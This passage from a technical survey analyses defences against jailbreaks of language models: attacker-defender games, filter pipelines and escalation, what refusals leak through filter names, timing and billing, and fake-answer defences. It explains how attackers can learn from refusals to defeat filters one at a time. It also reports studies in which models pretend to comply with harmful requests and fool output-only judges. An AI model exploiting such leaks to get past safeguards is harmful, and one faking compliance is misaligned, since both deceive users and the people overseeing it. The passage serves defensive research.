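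These theorems are about averages over many rounds, but a safety pipeline may fail badly if a single attack succeeds. A typical regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 100 attempts it can allow ten or so that don't follow the average, which is a weak guarantee for a defender trying to prevent the first success.

### Games about attacks on language models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model an attacker who has one of several harmful goals and hides it behind one of n disguises. The defender has c units of effort to divide among pairs of goal and disguise, and one unit is enough to detect a pair every time. If effort on one disguise doesn't help with any other, the attacker's equilibrium chance of success is:

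> 1 − (c/n) × (probability of the most common goal)

Suppose there are ten disguises, two units of effort, and four goals with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The attacker will use whichever disguise the defender neglects, so the defender must cover all ten equally to protect against a goal. The defender does best by putting both units into the most common goal, which gives a detection rate of 0.2 for that goal and zero for the others. Attacks then succeed with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. With twenty disguises, the probability rises to 96%. In the experiments, attacks also succeeded more often when more disguises were available.

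Wu and colleagues also prove that a learner in this game never beats the best responder against the same defence, as the first section argued in general. The learner's detection rate is an average over the disguises he tries, so it can't be lower than the rate for the least detected of them. The proof doesn't cover how many attempts the learner's search takes.

The defender does far better in the model by misleading the attacker about which disguise is weakest. If the attacker always uses the decoy, the defender needs only one unit of effort to protect against each goal. Two units then cover the two most common goals, and the attacker's success rate falls from 92% to 30%. This assumes that the attacker believes the false signal. A real attacker might check whether the answers are useful, and honest users might also receive misleading answers.

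This game has no penalty for false refusals. Wu and colleagues intend the effort budget to represent lost usefulness, among other limits, but a budget can't show which honest requests a given defence would refuse. They also represent the whole defence as a single detection rate for each pair, so the game doesn't model the order of filters. The later discussion of filter placement covers a game with layered defences.

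Conversations add another difficulty, because a reply that is safe now can help the attacker later. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation as a tree of moves in which the defender can accept, reject or redirect each prompt. A redirection, such as an offer of safer information, prevents immediate harm but may give the attacker something to build on. Both players see the full history, and in principle the defender can work backwards from the end of the conversation to find the best reply at every point.

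The defender's payoff is −1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, so rejecting every prompt is an optimal strategy. The full game tree is too large to solve, so Han and Zhu look for a local equilibrium, in which, if the current prompt fails, the average success rate of nearby prompts is at most a small ε. This is a weak standard against a persistent attacker. Even if only 2% of nearby prompts succeed, an attacker who tries 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding one that works.

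### Games for training the model

Other researchers use attacker-defender games to train language models. In these games, the defender is the model and its moves are its answers. The games don't involve choosing or ordering filters, although their theorems can sound like guarantees for a whole system.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. A separate reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1, with a plain refusal scoring 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0, which they count as safe. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so the equilibrium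 score can't be negative. If any other prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantees safety only on average over the answers the model might give to a prompt. They use separate models for attacker and defender, and require the defender to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal, every answer the defender might give at equilibrium is safe, because a defender that sometimes gave an unsafe answer could score higher by giving the safe one instead. The main difficulty is reaching the equilibrium, which Wen and colleagues say is generally intractable to compute exactly for large language models.

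Neither theorem guarantees a useful model, since a model that refuses everything satisfies both. Both teams also penalise refusals of harmless requests during training. Liu and colleagues report that their method reduced attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that training reached the equilibrium.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the model produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the model complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, but only if each player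 can set the probability of every possible text separately. A neural network can't do that, because training it on one prompt changes its answers to others.

All these guarantees also depend on the judge. In the theorems of Liu and Wen, "safe" means that the reward model gives the answer an acceptable score. Judges make mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested three language models at recognising answers that help with a harmful request. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, agreed with human labels 89% of the time and missed 9% of the answers that did help. In a training game, neither player gains or loses from harm that the judge misses, so the defender has no incentive to avoid it.

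## Choosing filters and deciding which may clear a request

The games in the previous section reduce a defence to a few detection rates. A designer has to get those rates from real filters, and usually has more candidate filters than honest users would tolerate. The designer must choose which filters to run and decide whether any of them may clear a request without the others checking it.

### What another filter costs and adds

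If filter i refuses a fraction fᵢ of honest requests and the filters err independently, an all-must-pass pipeline refuses this fraction of honest requests:

> 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)⋯(1 − fₙ)

When filters each refuse a small share of honest requests, their refusal rates nearly add up. Ten filters that each independently refuse 1% of honest requests together refuse 9.6%. The total is lower if the filters tend to refuse the same requests, but it can't fall below the rate of the strictest filter.

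When filters share a fixed ceiling on refusals, adding one means loosening the thresholds of the others. Three filters that share a ceiling of 1%, for example, can each refuse only about a third of a percent. A new filter is worth adding only if it catches more attacks than the loosening lets through.

How much a filter adds depends on whether it catches attacks the others miss. In the running example, suppose B and C are guard models with similar training, and B misses every attack C misses. The last column shows the effect.

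| Filters | Honest requests refused | Fresh attacks that pass, independent errors | Fresh attacks that pass, if B misses all that C misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |
| A and C | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| B and C | 2.0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| A, B and C | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1% |

With independent errors, B and C are the best pair under a 2% ceiling. If their misses overlap completely, they are the worst pair, and adding B to A and C blocks more honest requests without stopping more attacks. The separate error rates of A, B and C are the same in both columns, so the designer can't use them to determine which column applies. Running every candidate on the same attacks and honest requests will show which filters stop attacks that the others miss.

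A designer can make a pipeline safer without refusing more harmless requests by replacing a weak filter with a better one. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their earlier pipeline with one that used less compute, refused fewer production requests and gave red-teamers fewer successes per attempt. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work at Enkrypt AI and included its guardrail in their tests, propose in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that no guardrail can let through less harm without refusing more harmless content, making answers less useful or adding delay. That claim holds for the threshold of a single filter but is too strong for a whole pipeline.

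### Overlap on a test set and under attack

Designers often hope that different kinds of filter will make different mistakes. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* before building the GuardChain pipeline. They compared a support vector machine, which classifies a prompt by how often words occur in it, with Mamba-130M, a small neural network that processes the words in order. On 5,924 test prompts, 23% of the errors overlapped.

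Majhi and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the two filters fail on separate inputs. Each filter misclassified about 4% of the prompts, and 23% of the prompts that fooled either filter fooled both. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 2%. A second filter can still catch many of the first one's errors, but a designer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the joint errors several times over.

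Filters that read different things may overlap less in what they catch. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of filters on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. A weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores also caught more attacks than a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, even though the two classifiers used more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges, which probably slightly overstates how well both pairs perform.

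These results describe the attacks in the collection. A learning attacker looks for requests that every filter misses, and such requests can exist even if the test set contains none. Two filters might both be weak against some unusual phrasing that a fixed attacker would rarely use. A learning attacker who notices that this phrasing helps will use it more, and once he finds a text that passes both filters, their errors overlap on all his later attempts. Low overlap on a test set is a good reason to prefer one pair of filters to another, but it doesn't limit what a learning attacker can find.

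Anthropic's earlier pipeline had this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes input and output filters meant to support each other, with the input filter blocking attempts to get around the output filter. Red-teamers later found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself.

### Automated selection against fixed tests

A designer can also let a program choose the settings. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested this on a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and a classifier that checked the answers had three settings, giving 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. Abdulkadir ran each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, a standard search program, then tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir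 retested the best five on the full sets. The search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time that testing all 48 took.

The search worked well, but the measure it optimised is doubtful because the same classifier filtered the answers and judged whether attacks had succeeded. In the "mild" setting, the filter substituted a fixed refusal for any answer with a harm score of 0.5 or more, yet the measured success rate of jailbreaks fell only from 98% to 90%. If the classifier used the same threshold to judge success, the remaining "successes" were refusals that it marked as harmful, presumably because its input still included the prompt.

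The measure for harmless prompts has a similar fault. It counts final answers that the classifier rates as harmful, so it improves when the filter replaces a good answer with a refusal. With the mild filter alone it fell from 42% to 22%, probably at least partly because false refusals increased. The "strict" setting was looser than the mild one, since it blocked only answers that scored 0.8 or more.

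The best of the 48 configurations may also rank first partly by chance, because with 50 prompts a measured success rate near 45% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Larger test sets and a separate judge would help with all of these problems, but the test would still lack an attacker who responds to the chosen configuration. A search over fixed prompts tends to favour settings whose weaknesses those prompts happen to miss.

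### How an escalating pipeline decides

Escalating pipelines differ in what they let an early filter do. Each stage of GuardChain scores a prompt from 0 to 1 and then does one of three things:

1. If the score is above 0.65, the stage blocks the prompt.
2. If the score is below 0.35, the stage clears the prompt and no later stage runs.
3. Otherwise, the stage passes the prompt upward to the next one.

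The first stage matches known text patterns, the second applies decision trees to word frequencies, and the third is Mamba-130M. When the attacks came from the same sources as the training data, only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba-130M.

On familiar attacks, the full pipeline scored lower than two of its filters did alone. Majhi and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked prompts that were attacks. The decision trees scored 0.968 alone and Mamba 0.960, but the full pipeline scored 0.911. Putting the pattern-matching stage before the decision trees had already lowered their score to 0.909. The pattern-matching stage decided 18% of prompts by itself, and later stages could not correct its mistakes.

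A designer can decide separately which filters may block a request and which may clear it. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' pipelines can clear or escalate a request but can't refuse it. Its false alarms therefore use extra compute without turning honest users away, so the designer can set a much lower threshold for escalating.

Suppose A works this way in the running example and sends only the 5% most suspicious requests to C. The average cost per request is:

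> A on everything, C on 5%: 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units
> A and C on everything: 1 + 20 = 21 units

False refusals also fall, because only C can refuse a request. If C's mistakes were independent of A's score, C would wrongly refuse 1% of the 5% of honest requests that reach it, or 0.05% of all honest requests. But C will often flag the same honest requests that A does, so the real figure is between 0.05% and 1%. An all-must-pass pipeline of A and C refuses about 1.5% of honest requests.

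### What early clearance costs in security

In this pipeline, C alone decides the requests that A escalates, so an attack succeeds if A clears it, or if A escalates it and C lets it through. An attack that C would miss succeeds whether A clears it or escalates it, so putting A in front of C can't stop any additional attacks. Adding A also lets through any attack that A clears and C would have stopped.

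To escalate 5% of requests, A has to be stricter than in the original table, where it let through 20% of fresh attacks. Suppose it now clears 8% of them. C then lets through 5% of the other 92%, so 12.6% of fresh attacks get through in total.

| Pipeline | Fresh attacks that pass | At least one success in 10 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 5% | 40% |
| A and C, all-must-pass | 1% | 10% |
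| A clears, C checks the rest | 12.6% | 74% |

A learner can do better than this, because he can ignore C and concentrate on A, which is usually the weaker filter. Replacing C with a perfect filter wouldn't help, since A would still clear 8% of fresh attempts.

GuardChain had this problem with unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues trained the second stage on prompts from four sources and tested the pipeline on 3,196 attacks from five other sources. The first two stages missed 2,307 of them, or 72.2%. The decision trees gave almost no weight to words missing from their training data, so many attacks with unfamiliar wording got low scores instead of the uncertain scores that would have triggered escalation.

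Majhi and colleagues say that all 2,307 attacks were confidently cleared, but Mamba later stopped 397 of them, so at most 1,910 (60%) can have skipped it. Even so, early clearance greatly weakened the full pipeline, which stopped 40% of the attacks, while Mamba stopped 97.5% when it ran alone on everything.

A theorem about image classifiers shows that strong filters don't prevent this. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that can sometimes certify a verdict, meaning they prove that no small change to the image would alter it. The cascade tries the classifiers in order and uses the first certified verdict. Suppose the first classifier can't certify its verdict on an image, but the second certifies that the image shows a cat. If the image is altered slightly, the first classifier may be able to certify that it shows a dog.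 The cascade's verdict then changes from cat to dog, even though both certificates are correct.

In their tests, one cascade was supposedly accurate and certified on 97% of images but was only 11% accurate under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member. Text filters rarely come with certificates like these, so the numbers don't apply to them, but a cascade of text filters can fail in the same way if a small rewording moves a request that C would stop into the range that A clears. In an all-must-pass pipeline, if C stops a text and every slight variation of it, the pipeline does too.

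### Making early clearance safer

The simplest remedy is to let the first filter clear fewer requests. If A escalates 20% of requests instead of 5%, the average cost rises from 2 units to 5, and at 50% it is 11. When Majhi and colleagues widened GuardChain's escalation range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, its F1 on unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573, and the average delay rose from 39 to 43 milliseconds. F1 on familiar attacks barely changed. This remedy works for attacks that the first filter scores as somewhat suspicious, but not for those it scores very low.

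A provider can also send a random sample of cleared requests to C. Auditing 2% of what A clears adds 0.02 × 0.95 × 20 = 0.38 units per request. An attacker who reuses a text that A clears and C would stop has an even chance of being audited within 35 uses, so audits can end a long campaign but will probably miss the first successful attack.

False alarms are the larger drawback of audits. If every million requests include 100 fresh attacks, A clears about eight of them, and the audit checks one of those cleared attacks in roughly every six million requests. In that span, C could raise more than 1,000 false alarms. A provider would do better to look for accounts or texts that recur across alarms than to act on each one.

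Another option is to use a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, as the first stage. A disguise that gets past a small separate filter may not get past a probe, because the main model still has to interpret the request to answer it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks from a fixed collection got past a probe on all of the model's layers about 1.4% of the time. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

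Probes also miss some kinds of attack. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 3% of those, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model used as a filter, missed 21% of the stories. Kramár and colleagues call the story test adaptive red-teaming, but the other model rewrote each attack once and couldn't learn from refusals because it didn't see any.

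When a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

A probe also covers only what its developers trained it to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first line of defence because they take little compute, but warns that they will miss risks their developers overlook. Covering many risks can require many probes, and *GateWatch* (2026) points out that ordinary probes are hard to interpret and that running large numbers of them takes a lot of compute.

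Some attacks are detectable only across several messages. GuardChain judges each prompt separately, so an attacker can spread a harmful request over messages that each look innocent. Majhi and colleagues tried two second-stage classifiers on 500 five-message conversations that became steadily more harmful. The decision trees flagged every conversation, 96% of them by the second message, while the support vector machine flagged 71% only at the last message. The conversations followed a template, which probably made them easier to catch than a real attacker's.

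A provider could instead run C on each conversation after it ends. If conversations contain ten requests on average, this adds at least 2 units per request, doubling what the escalating pipeline uses. The review comes too late to stop the answer, but the provider can act on it by closing the account or repairing A.

Faster strong filters may reduce the need for these remedies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a guard model with 8 billion parameters to reason internally instead of writing out its reasoning before each verdict. It took 57 milliseconds per decision, compared with 792 for the model it was built from, and was slightly more accurate. If C became that much faster, a designer might run it on every request.

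### Pipelines that developers have deployed

Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system cards (public safety reports) for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe two-tier monitors. In the GPT-5 system, a fast classifier first checks whether the content is related to biology, and only related content goes to a second classifier that uses more compute.

It is easier to recognise that a request is about biology than that it is harmful. To be cleared by the first tier, an attacker has to hide the request's subject as well as its purpose, which may also make the answer less useful to him. But biologists' ordinary questions all go to the second tier, and each new area of risk needs its own topic filter.

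Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges directly. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in turn. They counted an attack as high-risk if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Production requests refused | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
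| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, both reading prompt and answer | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second design was a response to attacks that got past the separate filters. The third design added a first-stage filter that used one-third as much compute as the second-stage filter. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The new design used 5.4 times less compute than the single filter, but updating the second-stage filter alone accounted for a factor of three, so escalation and the remaining changes contributed a factor of about 1.8.

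Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the remaining compute overhead. When the probe in this design escalates a request, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%), so the pipeline can stop some attacks that the classifier alone would pass.

The red-teaming results favour the newer designs but can't be used to rank them. If the last design were as weak as the first, the expected number of high-risk attacks found in 198,000 queries would be about four, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer designs are more convincing, with eight high-risk attacks found in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. The bounties and some of the questions changed between tests, though, so even this comparison is rough.

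Test results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage design that got all eight questions answered in the required detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

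## Deciding what a refused user can observe

The refusal signal affects how fast an attacker improves, so the designer also has to decide what users can observe when the pipeline stops a request.

### How much a refusal gives away

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that was nearly certain beforehand carries far less.

A fresh attack attempt on filters A, B and C fails 99.9% of the time. If the attacker sees only whether it failed, each reply carries about 0.011 bits on average. If refusals also name the filter, there are four possible replies: a refusal from A (80% of attempts), from B (18%), from C (1.9%), or an answer (0.1%). Each reply then carries about 0.82 bits on average, roughly 70 times as much. Picking one possibility out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the attacker needs about 870 replies if refusals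 don't name the filter and 12 if they do. These estimates are rough because the rates change as the attacker learns.

A score can reveal more than the name of a filter, because it shows an attacker whether a change helped even when the text still fails. A refusal reason chosen from a fixed list of eight carries at most three bits of information, but an explanation written for the individual request can carry more.

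In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how extra information speeds up attacks on seven language models. Attackers who adapted to the replies needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer text, about 100 when they also saw the model's probabilities for each word, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Doubling the information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers who paraphrased their requests without using the replies gained much less.

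These signals came from the models' answers, not from filters, so the numbers don't carry over to a pipeline. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the error to ε when each query leaks I bits. This can't hold in general, because a reply that settles a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and leaves no error after a single query, while the formula gives a minimum of about ten queries for an error of 0.1%. Their version for secrets with very many possible values is sounder, and the measured pattern doesn't depend on the theorem.

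### A thousand attempts or thirty-five

Suppose the attacker can't tell which filter stopped him, and each attempt is an independent guess that has to pass A, B and C at once. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, he needs an average of 1/p attempts to get his first success. Here p is 0.001, so that average is 1,000.

Now suppose each refusal names the filter, and he can rework a text that has passed one filter without losing that pass. He can then deal with the filters one at a time:

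> filter hidden, fresh guesses: 1/(0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 1,000 attempts
> filter known, progress kept: 1/0.2 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.05 = 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 attempts

(The exact figure is 33 if the text that first passes A counts as the first try at B, and likewise for C.) With 100 attempts, the attacker who starts over each time succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and the one who keeps his progress succeeds about 98% of the time.

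Adding a fourth filter that misses one attempt in ten would raise the expected number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 if attackers must get past all the filters at once, but only from 35 to 45 if they can work on each filter separately. A designer who multiplies miss rates to justify another filter is therefore assuming that attackers can't work on the filters separately.

A real attacker needs somewhere between 35 and 1,000 attempts. The higher figure applies if the attacker learns nothing from refusals. The lower one applies if the attacker never loses progress, but the filters may all read the same text, and a rewording that passes B can easily fail A. Suppose each revision has an even chance of failing each filter that the previous version passed, and the attacker returns to the previous version after any such failure. Passing B then takes an average of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 attempts, and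 passing C takes 1/(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 80. With the 5 attempts needed to pass A, the total is 105, still far fewer than the 1,000 needed without learning from refusals.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports that attackers obtained harmful answers 71% of the time when they could see which layer had refused them, compared with 33% when they prepared their attacks on a different system. The attackers in the second test also had no direct access to the target, so the refusal signal doesn't account for the whole difference. Attackers can still do better than blind guessing when the filter's name is hidden, as the 33% success rate shows.

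Researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere recommend that every kind of refusal have the same format and response time. They also advise providers to keep their filter models separate from publicly available ones, which makes it harder for attackers to practise on public models. A pipeline can go further by combining several scores into one verdict, as Cunningham and colleagues do with their probe and classifier, so that refusals don't come from a single filter that an attacker could identify.

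### Refusals that take different times

If the pipeline stops at the first refusal, response time can reveal which filter refused, even when every refusal has the same wording. Suppose filters A, B and C run in that order and take 5, 20 and 100 milliseconds. A refusal from A then arrives after 5 milliseconds, one from B after 25 and one from C after 125. Network delays blur these differences, but an attacker can send the same text several times and average the results, though this uses up attempts.

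The simplest remedy is to run all three filters on every request and reply only when they have all finished. On honest traffic this uses 25 units per request instead of 24.68, about 1.3% more. Running the filters in parallel uses the same amount. Users whose requests pass don't wait any longer.

Running the filters in parallel also cuts the wait from 125 milliseconds to 100, but the pipeline must still hold every refusal until the slowest filter has finished. Otherwise, refusals from filter A will arrive sooner than the others.

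A designer could instead stop early and delay the refusal until the last filter would have finished. This keeps the average cost at 24.68 units. *Mirage* (2026) applies the same idea to another leak. Providers often store a model's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. The answer to the later prompt then starts sooner, so its sender can infer that someone else recently sent the same text. *Mirage* proposes reusing the stored work but delaying the answer until it would have started without the reuse.

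The delay has to vary convincingly, because filters take longer on long texts and busy servers. Refusals that always arrived after exactly 125 milliseconds would stand out. *Isonomy* (2026), which deals with the same leak as *Mirage*, aims for response times with the same distribution, not just the same average, with and without reuse. It also treats usage figures, bills and rate limits as observable to an attacker.

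Artificial delays hardly seem worthwhile in an all-must-pass pipeline. They save about 1.3% compared with running every filter, which produces realistic timing automatically. Running every filter also lets the provider see what each one would have decided about every request.

In an escalating pipeline, accepted requests also reveal information. If A clears 95% of requests and sends the rest to C, a quick answer shows that A found nothing suspicious. Running C every time would hide this, but it would raise the cost from 2 units to 21 and remove the savings from escalating. Delaying the quick answers keeps the cost at 2 units, but nearly every honest user then waits an extra 100 milliseconds, unless C can run while the model is writing.

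### Refusals after the model has started to answer

Hiding the difference between a prompt filter and an answer filter costs more, because the model has to write an answer before an answer filter can refuse it. Suppose C reads answers, A and B read prompts, and the model uses 1,000 units per answer. The average for an honest request is:

> stop at the first refusal: 1 + 0.995 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.99 × 1,020 ≈ 1,009.7 units
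> run everything every time: 1 + 4 + 1,000 + 20 = 1,025 units

The increase is about 15 units per request, compared with 0.3 when all three filters read the prompt. Those 15 units are only 1.5% of the total, because honest users seldom trigger A or B. But a new attack attempt uses about 1,025 units if the pipeline doesn't stop early, compared with about 22 if it does, so many attacks could use a lot of resources.

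Delaying refusals from A and B avoids the wasted answers, but a refused user might wait many seconds for a single sentence. The delay would also have to vary the way real answers vary in length.

Neither remedy works if the service streams its answers, showing each word as the model writes it. When a filter stops an answer halfway, the user can see that his prompt reached the model. McKenzie and colleagues add that streaming may let part of a harmful answer out before the filter reacts. To fully hide which stage refused a request, the provider would have to hold back every answer until it was complete, which users of a chat service would probably object to.

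Providers who stream should therefore assume that attackers can tell a refused prompt from a refused answer. They can still hide which of several filters on the same side objected. How much this helps depends on which filters share a side, still assuming that the attacker keeps his progress:

| What a refusal shows | Filters on the prompt | Filters on the answer | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
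| Only that the request failed | any | any | 1,000 |
| Prompt or answer | A | B and C | 5 + 200 = 205 |
| Prompt or answer | A and B | C | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| The exact filter | any | any | 35 |

The attacker has to pass all the filters on the same side together, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply. Putting the two strongest filters on the same side works best. Hiding only the difference between A and B merely doubles the attacker's work.

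### Rerouting and partial answers

Instead of refusing, a provider can give a safe partial answer, such as a history of explosives in reply to a request for a bomb recipe. The attacker learns less from this than from a refusal, because he has to judge whether the answer brings him closer to his goal. It also gives an honest student something useful. The drawback is that a harmless reply can still help with a later question, as it can in Han and Zhu's game.

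Rerouting sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes filters that detect requests on topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other fields, and pass them to one of the company's Opus models. On tests of hacking skill, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, the fallback model, because the filters triggered so reliably. Those tests measured ability, so they don't show how well rerouting would work against someone who disguises their requests.

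The main advantage of rerouting to a weaker model is that mistakes do less harm to honest users. In the game between defender and attacker, C was worth adding to A and B only if one successful attack did more harm than about 5,200 false refusals. If an answer from a weaker model does an honest user only a tenth as much harm as a refusal, that figure falls to about 520, and the provider can use much broader filters. The calculation assumes that the weaker model can't give the attacker what he wants, so rerouting suits dangers that only the strongest models create.

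A pipeline can tell users when it reroutes their requests to another model, as Anthropic's does. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, so the label also indicates which topic triggered the switch.

The bill can also help a refused user work out which filter triggered. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if the biology filter triggered, but not if the cybersecurity filter did. It charges in the categories where its false refusals are rarest, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the same rule for later models. When a filter interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the words already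 written, so the bill also shows that the prompt wasn't blocked before the answer began.

Naming the topic that triggered a block probably tells an attacker very little. Someone who asks about a virus already knows that his question concerns biology. He doesn't know which filter blocked the request or how close he came to passing, which he needs to know to improve. The topic can help an honest user, though, because the block may have come from a file or search result that the user never typed. According to the help page, editing the message before retrying often works. This is sensible advice for honest users, but attackers who learn from refusals do the same thing.

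OpenAI has responded both to single requests and to whole accounts. When it began rerouting suspicious requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, some of its tools could not show users a notice. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* promised notices in all of them within days and said affected accounts could regain access through a verification programme. By then, a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* suspected the company of testing other models on customers without telling them.

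OpenAI describes a system for API customers that may temporarily suspend an organisation's access and return the error code cyber_policy once suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. A suspension reveals less about any single text than a refusal does, because many requests may have contributed to it. But it also cuts off everyone in the organisation, including people who asked nothing suspicious. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks on GPT-5.3-Codex with checks on individual requests, which would disrupt honest users less but give attackers more precise feedback.

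### Misleading answers

Some researchers propose answering attackers with convincing nonsense. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a system called ProAct that works in three steps:

1. It watches for refusals by the main model.
2. When it finds one, a second model writes a harmless text that looks like the forbidden answer. This model sees only a summary of the request, so that it is less likely to include anything dangerous.
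3. A third model judges whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't.

If an automated attack tool accepts the fake response as real, it records a success and stops searching. A single detection can therefore end an attack that might otherwise have continued until some attempt got past the filter.

Zhao and colleagues tried four attack tools on six models with four sets of questions. ProAct reduced the success rate to below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, and the largest reduction was 94 percentage points. The strongest tool still succeeded more than half the time in 12 of its 24 tests. When ProAct also reacted to the refusals of a separate output filter, that tool's success rate fell to 2% or less on one of the models.

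By default, the attack tools and ProAct used the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge answers, so ProAct could test its fakes on the model they had to fool. This only partly explains their success, since 89% of the fakes also passed as genuine when the stronger GPT-5 served as ProAct's judge. But many fakes were harmless text in Base64 or Morse code, and a person who decoded one would find nothing useful.

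In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the attacker busy instead of making him stop. When their system detects that a conversation is becoming harmful, it responds with delays, vague suggestions and false leads, while another component analyses the attacker's behaviour. They report that attack success fell by 68.77% on average compared with other defences, and that attackers used more time and computing. They tested old models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations.

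Both defences depend on whether the attacker can check an answer. If he can recognise a fake, he learns as much from it as from a refusal. Code is often easy to test, but a chemical procedure is much harder to check, and a false one might waste weeks of an attacker's time.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that some models already fake compliance with harmful requests without special training. In its tests, more than 80 models could refuse a harmful request, comply, or pretend to comply, and many tended to pretend. The fake answers fooled every judge that looked only at the output, but probes could usually detect them in the larger models tested.

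A provider that measures its safeguards with an ordinary judge will also count its own fakes as successful attacks. The study warns that fakes may only delay attackers while giving the provider a false sense of security. It advises against encouraging the behaviour, because a model that learns to deceive malicious users might deceive others.

The strongest reason for caution is that many honest users would receive fake answers. ProAct reacts to every refusal, and in the running example more than 99% of refusals go to honest users. A nurse whose question about an overdose triggered a filter could receive an invented dose. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured usefulness on an instruction-following test, where few prompts are likely to trigger a refusal.

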